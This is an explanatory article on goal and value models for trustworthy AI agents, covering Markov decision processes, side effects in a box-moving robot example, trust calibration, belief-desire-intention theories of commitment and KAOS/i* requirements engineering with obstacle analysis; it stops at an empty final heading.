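# Goal models and value models in the design of trustworthy artificial agents

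## What it means to specify an agent's goals and to trust the agent

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to pursue an objective. Robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and software assistants that book trips are all agents. The agent works out its own sequence of actions, but a person has to supply the objective, and much research on trustworthy agents is about how to write it down. A goal model is a graph that breaks a broad purpose into smaller goals and shows which person or part of the system is responsible for each. A value model ranks outcomes so that the agent can choose between different ways of reaching a goal. People can read both models before the agent runs, compare them with what it does, and correct them.

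Goal models come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do, and why, before anyone builds it. Value models owe more to decision theory and research on automated planning. Ordinary users now do some of this work themselves, by specifying what they want an agent to do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that have their own computers and work across whatever apps the user connects. The user gives these agents goals and defines what they can do on their own.

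### Agents and their models

Planning researchers often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choices under uncertainty. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) writes it for a box-pushing robot as a list of six items, ⟨S, A, T, R, s₀, s_G⟩. S is the set of states, each of which describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot and the box. A is the set of actions, such as moving one square to the left. T gives the transition probabilities, where T(s, a, s′) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This lets a designer allow for a wheel that slips one time in ten. R is the reward, a number attached to each action in each state; minus one per step is a natural choice when speed matters. The last two items, s₀ and s_G, are the start state and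 the goal state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. Its expected total reward from a state s is the reward for the next action plus the expected total from wherever that action leads:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) · V^π(s′)

Planning then means looking for the policy with the highest V at the start state.

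An agent's policy can respond only to features that the designer included in the states. If the states include only the positions of the robot and the box, a room with a clean rug and the same room with a dirty one are the same state, and no policy can treat them differently. Feedback may not fix this because, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out, methods for learning from a user's complaints usually assume that the agent's states already contain the features it needs, and a model built for one task may lack them.

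Nobody writes out states and transition probabilities for a language-model assistant that organises a birthday party. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, therefore describe agency more loosely, as the ability to carry out sequences of actions over an extended period to meet a high-level goal, without anyone specifying each action in advance. They doubt that such assistants have intentions in the sense that people do. The looser description is enough for most purposes, but without the formula above we can't state exactly what the agent is optimising.

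### Goals, utilities and human values

A goal is a condition that the agent is meant to bring about, keep true or prevent. For example, an agent may have to get a box to the far wall, keep its battery above ten per cent, and avoid colliding with a person. Unless someone specifies degrees of success, a goal is either met or not met, so it gives no basis for choosing between two plans that both meet it.

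An agent needs a ranking of outcomes to choose between them. Designers usually express this ranking as utility, a number assigned to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. A human value, by contrast, is a principle that people care about, such as privacy or autonomy.

Researchers use "value" in both senses, sometimes within one research group. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write of the "optimal value" of the robot's task, meaning the highest expected total reward, the V of the formula. A year earlier, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) discussed agents whose objectives fail to align with "human values", meaning what people care about. The meaning of "utility" also varies. In the box-pushing paper, it is the user's gain from rearranging the room, calculated as the reduction in damage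 minus the cost of rearranging it.

Company documents use "value" in the ethical sense. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced that the company had reorganised its public description of intended model behaviour around five "values". Mowshowitz (2026) lists these in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and all five are principles: be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care. He adds that they frequently conflict. An agent can add up rewards and pick the largest sum, but it cannot weigh "facilitate human agency" against four extra steps across a room until somebody turns the principle into something it can compare or check. The safest usage is "utility" for the number, "human value" for the principle, and "value model" for any explicit ranking of outcomes, whether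 it is based on utility or human values.

### Trust and trustworthiness

According to *In AI We Trust?* (2019), empirical studies most often define trust in machines as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, make the link to goals stricter by formalising a theory in which a person always trusts a robot for a particular goal. This trust consists of believing that the robot is able to achieve the goal (competence) and willing to do so (disposition).

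Manzini and colleagues define trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever they trust. People can easily trust a system more or less than it deserves. Huang and colleagues attribute a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot to the driver's over-reliance. A user who underestimates a machine makes the opposite mistake and leaves a useful tool unused. Researchers call trust calibrated when the attitude matches the property. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) sets the target as appropriate reliance, which means that users should recognise the situations in which the system is reliable and adapt to them. Raising average trust is not part of that aim and can even do harm, since Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour may make up for low reliability in users' eyes.

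Some philosophers think the word "trust" is misused when applied to machines. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports wide agreement that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". People rely on an alarm clock, for example, but it cannot betray them. On many accounts the extra factor is a belief about the other party's motives or commitments, so a machine that has neither is not the kind of thing people can trust. Simion and Kelp (2023) reply that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that an artefact's design function supplies norms for it to fulfil. *Honesty and Its Limits* objects that a mere tool does not have the kind of obligations that could ground trustworthiness. Manzini and colleagues argue that AI systems are opaque and partly unpredictable, and that this uncertainty is enough for the concept of trust to apply, even if the systems have no inner commitments.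 They add that users also trust, or distrust, the developers behind these systems.

Whether Simion and Kelp or the sceptics are right seems to matter little for the design of agents. A written goal is a good candidate for what the agent is obliged to do if Simion and Kelp are right, and it is still what the user relies on the agent to do if the sceptics are. Either way, the user needs evidence. Manzini and colleagues count trust as justified when the evidence available to the user gives good reason for it, and they note that the more evidence someone has, the less they need to trust.

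Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a harder objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrated trust needs a fixed standard of correctness, which exists only for problems where someone can list the relevant states, consequences and objectives in advance. They call these problems small-world. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct, but that path has no trees, and the hiker gets soaked, slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was entirely trustworthy about path length, but not about which path the hiker should take.

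The tool's goal was "find the shortest path", with no mention of shelter. An explicit specification helps because anyone who reads it can see that shelter is missing. But it does not turn a large-world problem into a small-world one, and Benk and Sokol complain that in many experiments on trust, researchers make that substitution without noticing. A specification supports trust only in the matters it covers, and the hiker's injury came from something it left out.

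A user should at least be able to expect an agent to pursue the stated goal, stop or ask when it should, and leave other things alone. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company later reorganised, has a close counterpart in its "scope of autonomy", an understanding shared by assistant and user. The scope covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the acceptable side effects (money spent, data used) and the points at which it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with everything booked through a saved travel account. The approved response first sets out the flights, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, and asks for confirmation before booking anything.

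A document of this kind describes intended behaviour. OpenAI wrote in the same version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. Users and testers can hold the agent to the standard in the text, but they have to find out by other means whether the agent meets it.

### A box, a rug and a vase

Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room, and there are three ways to do it.

| Route | Steps | What happens on the way |
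|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | The box dirties a rug |
| B | 8 | The robot has to move a vase |
| C | 10 | Nothing else changes |

The elements of this example come from earlier work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase on the way, because its objective gives no weight to the vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) made a similar problem into a small test environment in which a box blocks the agent's path. The short route pushes the box to where the agent can never retrieve it, and the designers want the agent to take the longer route, which leaves the box retrievable. The rug comes from Saisubramanian and Zilberstein.

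All three routes satisfy the goal "box delivered". If the designer also penalizes each step, the robot takes route A. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the owner of a worn-out rug might well prefer A. Someone else might not mind the robot shifting a cheap vase but would hate to have it touch an heirloom. The goal includes none of these preferences. The example therefore raises the questions of what the specification left out, who notices the omission, and who may change the specification.

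Designers can add "keep the rug clean" to an agent's goal, but they cannot list everything the agent should avoid damaging. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that a room contains many kinds of "vase", including electrical sockets the agent could short out and walls it could damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about the harm it will do: designers find side effects hard to foresee, they test in settings unlike the ones where people use the product, and users differ in what they mind. Even a sensible goal does not prevent unwanted behavior. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. The goal was right, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds, which the developers later added.

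Side effects are hard to notice when designers check only the goal, because every route counts as a success if the box arrives. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that do not interfere with the task are typically the difficult ones to identify at design time. A better sensor is not enough, since a robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall without having any information that scratches are unwelcome. Designers often learn about side effects from users after a product is released. Robot vacuum cleaners were already on sale in Asia when one locked onto the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein try to identify side effects earlier by having the robot show the user sample runs of its plan, which the user checks for damage.

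Once somebody has noticed the problem, they may be able to change the room instead of the robot. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's approach, the user alters the room, for instance by taking up the rug, and the robot keeps its task and recomputes its route. If the specification itself has to change, it matters who has authority over the robot, since the manufacturer, the owner and a visiting child may all give it instructions. OpenAI's 2025 document ranks instructions by source, with the company's fixed "root" rules first, then developers' instructions, then users', and a higher instruction overrides a lower one. That version placed the rule on controlling side effects at the root level, but Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision moved it to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. He regretted the move, but also passed on the view that it changes little in practice,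 given what users could already do. In the box example, the owner could set aside a rule at that level by telling the robot to ignore the rug.

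## How theories of intention turn goals into commitments

A written goal does not specify how long the agent should keep pursuing it. The robot from the box example may find every route across the room blocked, or its owner may decide halfway through that the box can stay where it is. Whether the robot carries on depends on the kind of commitment it has made. Researchers took their account of commitment from the philosophy of action, where an intention is a goal that someone has committed to pursuing, usually with a plan.

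### Why intentions are more than desires and beliefs

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that the common philosophical view of intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs leaves out planning. On that view, intending to start a car is something like wanting the engine to run and believing that turning the key will make it run. But people also settle in advance what they will do, sometimes by picking one of several options that look equally good to them, and the decision then guides and coordinates what they do later. Intentions therefore have to fit together into one plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true, while desires can conflict. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

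*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied this idea to artificial agents. Thinking takes time, and the world can change in the meantime, so an agent that worked out the best action at every moment might solve a problem that no longer exists. Plans reduce the amount of thinking needed. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Plans can also be partial. She may decide to buy a book before deciding how to pay for it, and she can still plan to spend all her cash at lunch until she decides to pay for the book in cash.

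An agent that filtered out every option incompatible with its plan would be stuck with its first plan, so Bratman and colleagues add an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders. If the override is too sensitive, the agent keeps stopping to deliberate and then does what it had planned anyway. If it is too insensitive, the agent passes over options it would have chosen if it had considered them. Researchers have since run experiments on how often an agent should reconsider.

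Philosophers still dispute whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the reduction against Bratman's arguments, including the argument that intentions have their own inertia. Designers can probably leave this question open. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, note that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not store them separately. They still recommend separate stores, because these help the system communicate with people and should make it easier to build and verify. With separate stores, a user can check what an agent is committed to by looking at its stored intentions.

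### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, put commitment into logic by stating the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. They call a goal that meets these conditions a persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, agent x has the persistent goal p when three clauses hold:

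1. CHOOSE(x, LATER p): the agent has chosen that p should become true later.
2. BEL(x, ¬p): the agent believes that p is not true now.
3. BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p)): before the agent gives up this choice, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true (□ means "always").

For the robot, p could be "the box is at the far wall". The robot has to keep trying until it believes the box has arrived or never will. A "belief" here is information that the agent stores and acts on, and it can be wrong. If a faulty sensor reports that the box is in place, the robot may stop early without breaking any clause.

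The definition takes no account of why the agent wants p. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version with room for a reason, q:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

The agent believes that p is false and has the goal that p will be true at some time (◇p). It keeps that goal until it believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q, its reason for the goal, no longer holds. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver a box, and q is "a removal van is coming for the box". If the owner cancels the van and the robot learns of it, the robot may stop, even though the box is undelivered and the way is clear. The reason is often a larger goal, so losing one reason can release the agent from a whole chain of subgoals. But people who give instructions often leave out the reason, and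 an agent with no record of q can't notice when q stops holding.

Both definitions also allow an agent to give up without telling anyone. Levesque and colleagues found this inadequate for teams. They describe two drivers in a convoy, where A leads because B doesn't know the way home. If A realises that he doesn't know it either, and he has only his own persistent goal, he may speed off and leave B puzzled. Under their definition of joint commitment, a member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must try to make this known to the others. An assistant and its user are arguably a team in this sense, and a user would surely want to know that the assistant had stopped trying.

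Intending an action is a further step in Cohen and Levesque's theory. The agent must have a persistent goal to have done the action right after believing that it was about to do it, which excludes doing it by accident. Creel and colleagues take up three objections that Munindar Singh raised in 1992:

- Under certain assumptions, the theory implies that a persistent goal will come true even if the agent does nothing about it.
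- An agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice running, because it would have to believe that it had not just done what it had just done.
- An agent with several intentions has to know in advance how it will interleave all their steps.

To handle repeated actions, Creel and colleagues tie every intended action to an expected outcome. For example, a lumberjack who swings the same axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. They also assume that agents don't put off their commitments forever, and they allow a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a complete plan.

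### The belief-desire-intention loop

Rao and Georgeff turned the theory into a program that runs in a loop. Desires in their sense are objectives, which may conflict with one another. For the robot, one pass goes roughly as follows:

1. **Perceive.** New events join a queue, such as a request to move the box.
2. **Update beliefs.** The robot revises its stored information about where things are.
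3. **Generate options.** It finds the plans that fit the events and its beliefs. Here these are routes A, B and C.
4. **Select intentions.** It deliberates, picks one or more options and adds them to its intentions.
5. **Act.** If an intention calls for a basic action now, such as one push, the robot executes it.

The robot then drops the desires and intentions that it has satisfied or that have become impossible, and starts the loop again. In the published listing, new events arrive after the action, but this makes little difference because the steps repeat.

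Rao and Georgeff concede that no computer could run the ideal version, since it would have to work out everything that follows logically from the agent's beliefs. Their practical version stores only simple facts about the present and picks from a library of ready-made plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions or subgoals. They used this design in OASIS, an air-traffic system that was being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. One of its agents works out the best landing sequence and keeps to it until it believes all the aircraft have landed in that order, or no longer believes the next aircraft can meet its assigned time. As they describe it, classical decision theory would require the agent to recalculate the entire sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still land on time.

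### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

The landing agent is single-minded in the terms of *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), which distinguishes three commitment strategies by what releases an agent from an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also stop once it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as what it intends is still one of its goals. The table applies these strategies to the robot and its box.

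| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot believes the box has arrived | May stop | May stop | May stop |
| A fallen bookcase blocks every route, and the robot knows it | Must go on | May stop | May stop |
| The owner no longer wants the box moved, and the robot drops the goal | Must go on | Must go on | May stop |

The open-minded robot may stop at the bookcase because, in this logic, an agent can't have a goal that it believes is unachievable. In the last row, the single-minded robot goes on delivering a box that nobody wants moved, and probably dirties the rug on the way. The open-minded strategy looks safest for most users, provided that the robot's goals change when its owner changes their mind. But it makes the agent's behaviour depend on whoever can alter those goals. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about its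 ends but single-minded about its means. It can change its goals, but it doesn't reconsider a method once it has chosen one.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has achieved what it intends. The proof relies on an axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever. At the blocked route, the blind robot can therefore satisfy the axioms only by coming to believe, falsely, that the box has arrived. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, Rao and Georgeff have to assume that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents often can't meet this condition. They also admit that the theorem holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. In a further theorem, they prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs while doing so, which they think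 reasonable to expect "in a world free of surprises". A user can't rely on such a world, so the proofs alone give fairly weak grounds for trust.

### Goals as states and goals as procedures

In all these definitions a goal is a condition in the world, but many early programming languages for agents represented goals differently. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues point out that the "commitments" of one language, the "intentions" of another and the "goals" of a third were all structures built from actions, much like plans. They call these procedural goals, or goals-to-do. A declarative goal, or goal-to-be, describes a state to reach. For example, "push the box ten squares along route C" is a goal-to-do, and "the box is at the far wall" is a goal-to-be.

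Suppose the robot makes all ten pushes, but a wheel slips and the box ends up one square short. If the robot has stored only the procedure, it has finished and has no end state to compare with the box's position. If it has also stored the end state, it can check this against its beliefs, find a mismatch and push again. It can also stop partway through its plan if somebody else moves the box to the wall.

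In GOAL, the language that de Boer and colleagues propose, an agent has a belief base and a goal base, and it can't have a goal that it already believes to be true. When the agent comes to believe that it has achieved a goal, it must remove that goal from the goal base. Until then it keeps the goal, unless it deliberately drops it. Goals may conflict, so an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema, as long as it doesn't combine them into a single goal.

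A declarative goal makes it possible for an agent to notice failure but doesn't guarantee that it will. In GOAL, a basic action is an update of the agent's beliefs. If the programmer writes "push" so that it always records the box as one square further on, the robot will believe that ten pushes were enough, whatever the wheel did. To notice failure, the robot has to get its beliefs about the box's position from looking at the box. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic has a similar safeguard. It distinguishes doing an action from succeeding at it, and requires the agent to know only that it has done the action.

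### The filling and the pain

A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and be certain that it will hurt, without intending the pain. *Cohen and Levesque*, an online overview from 1994, lists seven properties that the two researchers required of a theory of intention, including that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect.

Logicians found it surprisingly hard to express how a patient can want a filling without wanting the pain she expects from it. Usually, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible, and has as goals whatever is true in every world it wants. Cohen and Levesque required every wanted world to be one the agent considers possible. If the patient wants a filling and thinks that fillings always hurt, every world she wants contains pain, so pain becomes one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque could still deny that pain was a persistent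 goal, because she would drop it if she came to believe that the filling would be painless. But Rao and Georgeff object that this reply fails for a patient who never stops expecting pain.

Their own solution loosens the link between the two sets of worlds. Every world that the patient considers possible must contain a version that she wants, but she may also want worlds that match nothing she considers possible, including one with a painless filling. Pain isn't a goal because it is missing from at least one world she wants. The device is slightly strange and doesn't remove the problem completely, because an agent still intends whatever follows logically from its combined intentions. Creel and colleagues acknowledge a remnant of the problem in Cohen and Levesque's theory and in their own revision. GOAL avoids the dentist case more simply, because a belief that fillings hurt belongs to the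 belief base and adds nothing to the goal base.

The difference affects what the agent does. If the filling turns out to be painless, the patient doesn't go back to the dentist to feel pain. She can take a painkiller beforehand, as Rao and Georgeff note, because she is free to reason about pain that she doesn't intend. Similarly, a robot that takes route A knowing that the box will dirty the rug won't look for ways to dirty it, and won't try again if the rug stays clean.

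But the robot won't look after the rug either. At the end of each pass through the loop, it checks which of its desires and intentions it has satisfied and which have become impossible. None of these concerns the rug, so the robot may predict the damage correctly and never check how bad it was. The patient takes a painkiller because she minds pain, but the robot responds only to what its designers built it to respond to. It therefore doesn't pursue foreseen effects outside its intentions, and by default it doesn't track them. Designers can change the default, for instance by adding a plan that a dirty rug triggers.

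Under the definitions above, giving the robot the goal "the rug is clean" wouldn't keep it from dirtying the rug. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes that the condition is false, and GOAL imposes the same restriction. A robot that starts with a clean rug could therefore adopt the goal only after dirtying the rug, so it would clean up afterwards but wouldn't choose another route beforehand. To protect a condition that already holds, designers need another method, such as filtering out plans that would break it or penalizing side effects.

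Calling an effect unintended doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Bratman describes a player who tries to hit a target in each of two video games at once, knowing that the machines make it impossible to hit both. He hits one through skill, so he hits it intentionally. Yet he can't rationally have intended to hit both, and since he treated the two alike, he intended neither in particular. Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without having intended that specific thing. So judgements of responsibility can affect what people call intentional without changing the account of what the agent was committed to. Similarly, an owner can blame the robot's designers for the dirt on the rug while accepting that the robot never intended it.

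### Intentions in language-model agents

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, maps beliefs, desires and intentions onto agents that use a language model to reason and call software tools. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory, from temporary notes on the current case to documents it can search. Desires correspond to goals from users, alerts or policies, together with constraints such as budgets and safety limits. Intentions correspond to active plans and queued tool calls.

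His running example is an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the goal manager sets a diagnosis task. The planner, often a language model, suggests that recent fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes to fetch detailed temperature data, run a simulation and, if the risk is too high, reduce the vehicle's power. Other components check these proposals before the agent acts on them. If a check fails, the agent leaves the vehicle alone and alerts a person. Once the agent has adopted a plan, it proceeds through validated steps unless something, such as new evidence, triggers reconsideration. This arrangement is much like the filter and override of Bratman and colleagues.

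One objection is that a language model has no separate store of intentions. It produces each action from the text in its context, and its "plan" may be a few lines that it wrote earlier. Its next output may contradict or ignore those lines, so "commitment" seems too strong a word for them.

Nowaczyk answers this objection by placing the commitment outside the model. The model may draft plans and suggest beliefs, but the surrounding software has to adopt, commit to, monitor and revise them under explicit rules. This seems right, but it meets the objection only if the model's tool calls have to pass through that software, because a model that can act directly can disregard a stored plan as easily as its own notes. Even then, the software's record shows what the system as a whole is committed to, not whether the model has anything like an intention of its own.

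Treating queued tool calls as intentions also has the same weakness as goals-to-do, since every call can run without error and still leave the user's goal unmet. Nowaczyk's design allows a check for this because it treats each intention as a contract, with preconditions that must hold before the agent starts, postconditions that must hold when it finishes, and invariants that must hold throughout. For example, "the battery is below its temperature limit" can be a postcondition, and an invariant can require that something already true, such as the rug being clean, stays true.

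## How a goal model breaks a purpose into requirements, and how obstacles are found

A persistent goal can't cover keeping a clean rug clean. Requirements engineers avoid this problem because many of the goals they write are about keeping things as they are. One of their main methods is KAOS, which Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues have developed since the early 1990s. An engineer using KAOS splits goals until a single agent, which can be a person, a device or a program, can take responsibility for each one. The engineer then looks for conditions under which each of these smaller goals would fail.

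### Achieve, Maintain and Avoid goals

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, classify goals by the pattern they impose over time. Three patterns do most of the work:

| Type | Pattern | Example for the box-moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊T | Once the owner asks, the box will at some point be at the far wall |
| Maintain | C ⇒ □G | Once the robot starts, the rug stays clean |
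| Avoid | C ⇒ □¬B | Once the robot starts, it never hits a person |

C is the current condition, T the target, G a good condition and B a bad one. As before, ◊ means "at some time" and □ means "always". The double arrow applies at every moment, so C ⇒ ◊T means that whenever C holds, T holds then or later. Engineers can add a deadline, as in ◊≤14min. They can also use the logic's "unless" operator to limit how long a Maintain goal lasts. For example, an ambulance should stay assigned to an incident unless it has already arrived there.

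Few people who commission a system can read such formulas. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde recommends using diagrams and precise sentences by default and formulas only for the critical parts.

### Splitting a goal and checking the split

The standard example in this literature is an ambulance service. A standard known as ORCON requires an ambulance to be at the scene within 14 minutes of a report in at least 95% of cases. Leaving the percentage aside for now, the goal is:

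IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14min AmbulanceOnScene

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, split it at a milestone, the moment when somebody or something allocates an ambulance to the incident:

IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤1min AmbulanceAllocated

AmbulanceAllocated ⇒ ◊≤13min AmbulanceOnScene

They then split the 13 minutes into two minutes for mobilizing the crew and 11 for the drive. They split mobilizing further into two cases, one where the ambulance is on the road and one where it is at its station.

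Each of these splits is an AND-refinement, in which meeting all the subgoals is enough to meet the parent goal. An OR-refinement gives alternative ways of meeting the parent. For example, the service could allocate the nearest ambulance in the whole city or only one from the same district. Engineers move down the graph by asking how the system will meet a goal, and up by asking why the goal is there. The upward links record the reason for each goal, which an agent needs to drop the goal when that reason no longer holds.

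An AND-refinement should pass three tests. In the formulas below, SG₁ to SGₙ are the subgoals and G is the parent. Dom is the set of domain properties, which are statements of fact about the setting, such as "no ambulance moves without a crew". ⊨ means "logically guarantees".

- **Complete:** {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G. The subgoals and the known facts guarantee the parent.
- **Consistent:** {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false. The subgoals don't contradict one another or the facts.
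- **Minimal:** if the engineer removes any one subgoal, the rest no longer guarantee G.

The split into 1 and 13 minutes is complete, consistent and minimal. If the second subgoal allowed 14 minutes, the refinement would be incomplete, because both subgoals could be met and the ambulance still arrive in the fifteenth minute. Adding a subgoal that kept every ambulance at its station would make the refinement inconsistent, and adding one that required crews to polish their vehicles would make it non-minimal. Van Lamsweerde explains that incomplete refinements lead to missing requirements, and non-minimal ones to unnecessary requirements.

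The minimality test needs some judgement, however, because a subgoal that looks unnecessary can be a useful backup when something fails. In Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's model, the service alerts a crew at its station both by fax and by phone. Either would be enough, so this refinement isn't minimal. But they suppose that the fax works in 90% of cases and the phone in 95%, so at least one of them works in 99.5%.

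Engineers can reuse refinement patterns that researchers have already proved correct, such as splitting a goal at a milestone or by cases, instead of proving every refinement from scratch. They can also have a program search for a sequence of events in which all the subgoals hold but the parent goal fails. If the program finds such a sequence, engineers can often use it to identify the missing subgoal.

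Refinement stops when each remaining goal, called a leaf goal, can be assigned to a single agent that can observe and control whatever the goal mentions. A leaf goal assigned to the new software is a requirement, and one assigned to anything in its environment is an assumption. If the dispatch software chooses ambulances, "allocate within one minute" is a requirement. "Arrive within 11 minutes of setting off" is an assumption about the crew, because the software cannot get them through a blocked street. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), van Lamsweerde writes that assumptions will "hopefully" hold thanks to regulations, physical laws and the like. How far a user can trust the 14-minute promise therefore depends on the assumptions as well as the requirements.

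### Dependencies and softgoals in i*

KAOS records which agent is responsible for a goal, but a user may also want to know who suffers if that agent fails. The i* framework (pronounced "eye-star"), which goes back to Eric Yu's 1995 dissertation, was designed around such relationships. Its name stands for "distributed intentionality". An i* model shows actors who depend on one another to achieve a goal, carry out a task or provide a resource. The University of Toronto's page on the framework describes these dependencies as sources of both opportunity and vulnerability. For example, dispatchers who depend on a crew don't have to drive, but they can do little if the crew ignores them.

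*Modelling Requirements for Content Recommendation Systems* (2016) explains that i* uses two kinds of diagram, one showing the dependencies between actors and the other showing each actor's interests and how different arrangements might serve them.

The second kind of diagram includes softgoals, which have no clear point at which they are met. "Keep callers well informed" is a softgoal, whereas "answer every call within ten seconds" is an ordinary goal. Analysts ask whether a softgoal is "satisficed", meaning achieved within acceptable limits, and draw links to show which choices help or hurt it. For example, cutting each call short lets the service answer calls faster but hurts the softgoal of keeping callers well informed.

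KAOS has softgoals too, so the difference is one of emphasis. Van Lamsweerde uses ordinary goals to derive what the system must do, and softgoals to choose between alternative designs. But the choice of notation affects what a computer can check. *ArgRE* (2026) describes a system for negotiating requirements between software agents. The system uses KAOS rather than GRL, a standardized language based on i*, because GRL has links for partial contributions but lacks the formal specifications required for automatic consistency checks. A team that mainly needs to find out whose interests a system affects might reasonably choose GRL instead.

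### Finding obstacles by negating a goal

First drafts of goals are usually too optimistic. An obstacle is a possible condition under which a goal is not met. For van Lamsweerde and Letier, O is an obstacle to G if it passes two tests:

1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G: given the known facts, O guarantees that the goal fails.
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false: O could happen, given those facts.

The second test rules out impossible cases. Engineers look for obstacles to leaf goals first because it is easier to think of ways to break a small, specific goal.

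For an Achieve goal, the search has three steps. The example here is the goal of mobilizing an allocated ambulance within two minutes.

1. **Negate the goal.** The negation of C ⇒ ◊T is ◊(C ∧ □¬T): at some time C holds, and T never follows. For the ambulance, this means that the service allocates one and two minutes pass without anyone mobilizing it.
2. **Find a necessary condition for the target.** One domain property is AmbulanceMobilized ⇒ CrewResponsive, since nobody can mobilize an ambulance whose crew doesn't respond.
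3. **Substitute the failure of that condition.** The obstacle is ◊(AmbulanceAllocated ∧ □≤2min ¬CrewResponsive): the service allocates an ambulance, and its crew doesn't respond for two minutes.

The engineer can then repeat the last two steps to find out why the crew might not respond, perhaps because the phone is broken. The results form a tree. In the published tree for the 11-minute drive, the ambulance may get lost, get stuck in traffic or break down. It gets lost when the area is unfamiliar and the GPS device doesn't work.

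Some of the most useful obstacles concern what an agent believes. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example of a meeting scheduler, people attend only if they have the right date in mind, so one obstacle is that a participant believes the wrong date. Their general rule of thumb is that whenever an agent has to keep track of something, engineers should consider that the information may be missing, late, out of date or confused with something else. They mention pilots who lose track of what the cockpit software is doing, a confusion responsible for a significant number of critical incidents. A similar check would have caught the error in the robot that records each push as a success even when its wheel slips.

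Software can do part of this search. In a technique that van Lamsweerde describes, a program finds two sequences of events, one in which the goal fails (the service allocates an ambulance, but the crew ignores the call) and one in which it succeeds. A learning program then proposes a general condition that covers the failure and excludes the success, in this case that an ambulance is allocated but its crew is not responsive. The engineer accepts or rejects this condition as an obstacle, and the programs search for failures that the accepted conditions don't cover. The search ends when the known facts imply that the goal will hold if none of the obstacles occurs.

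### Estimating likelihood and severity

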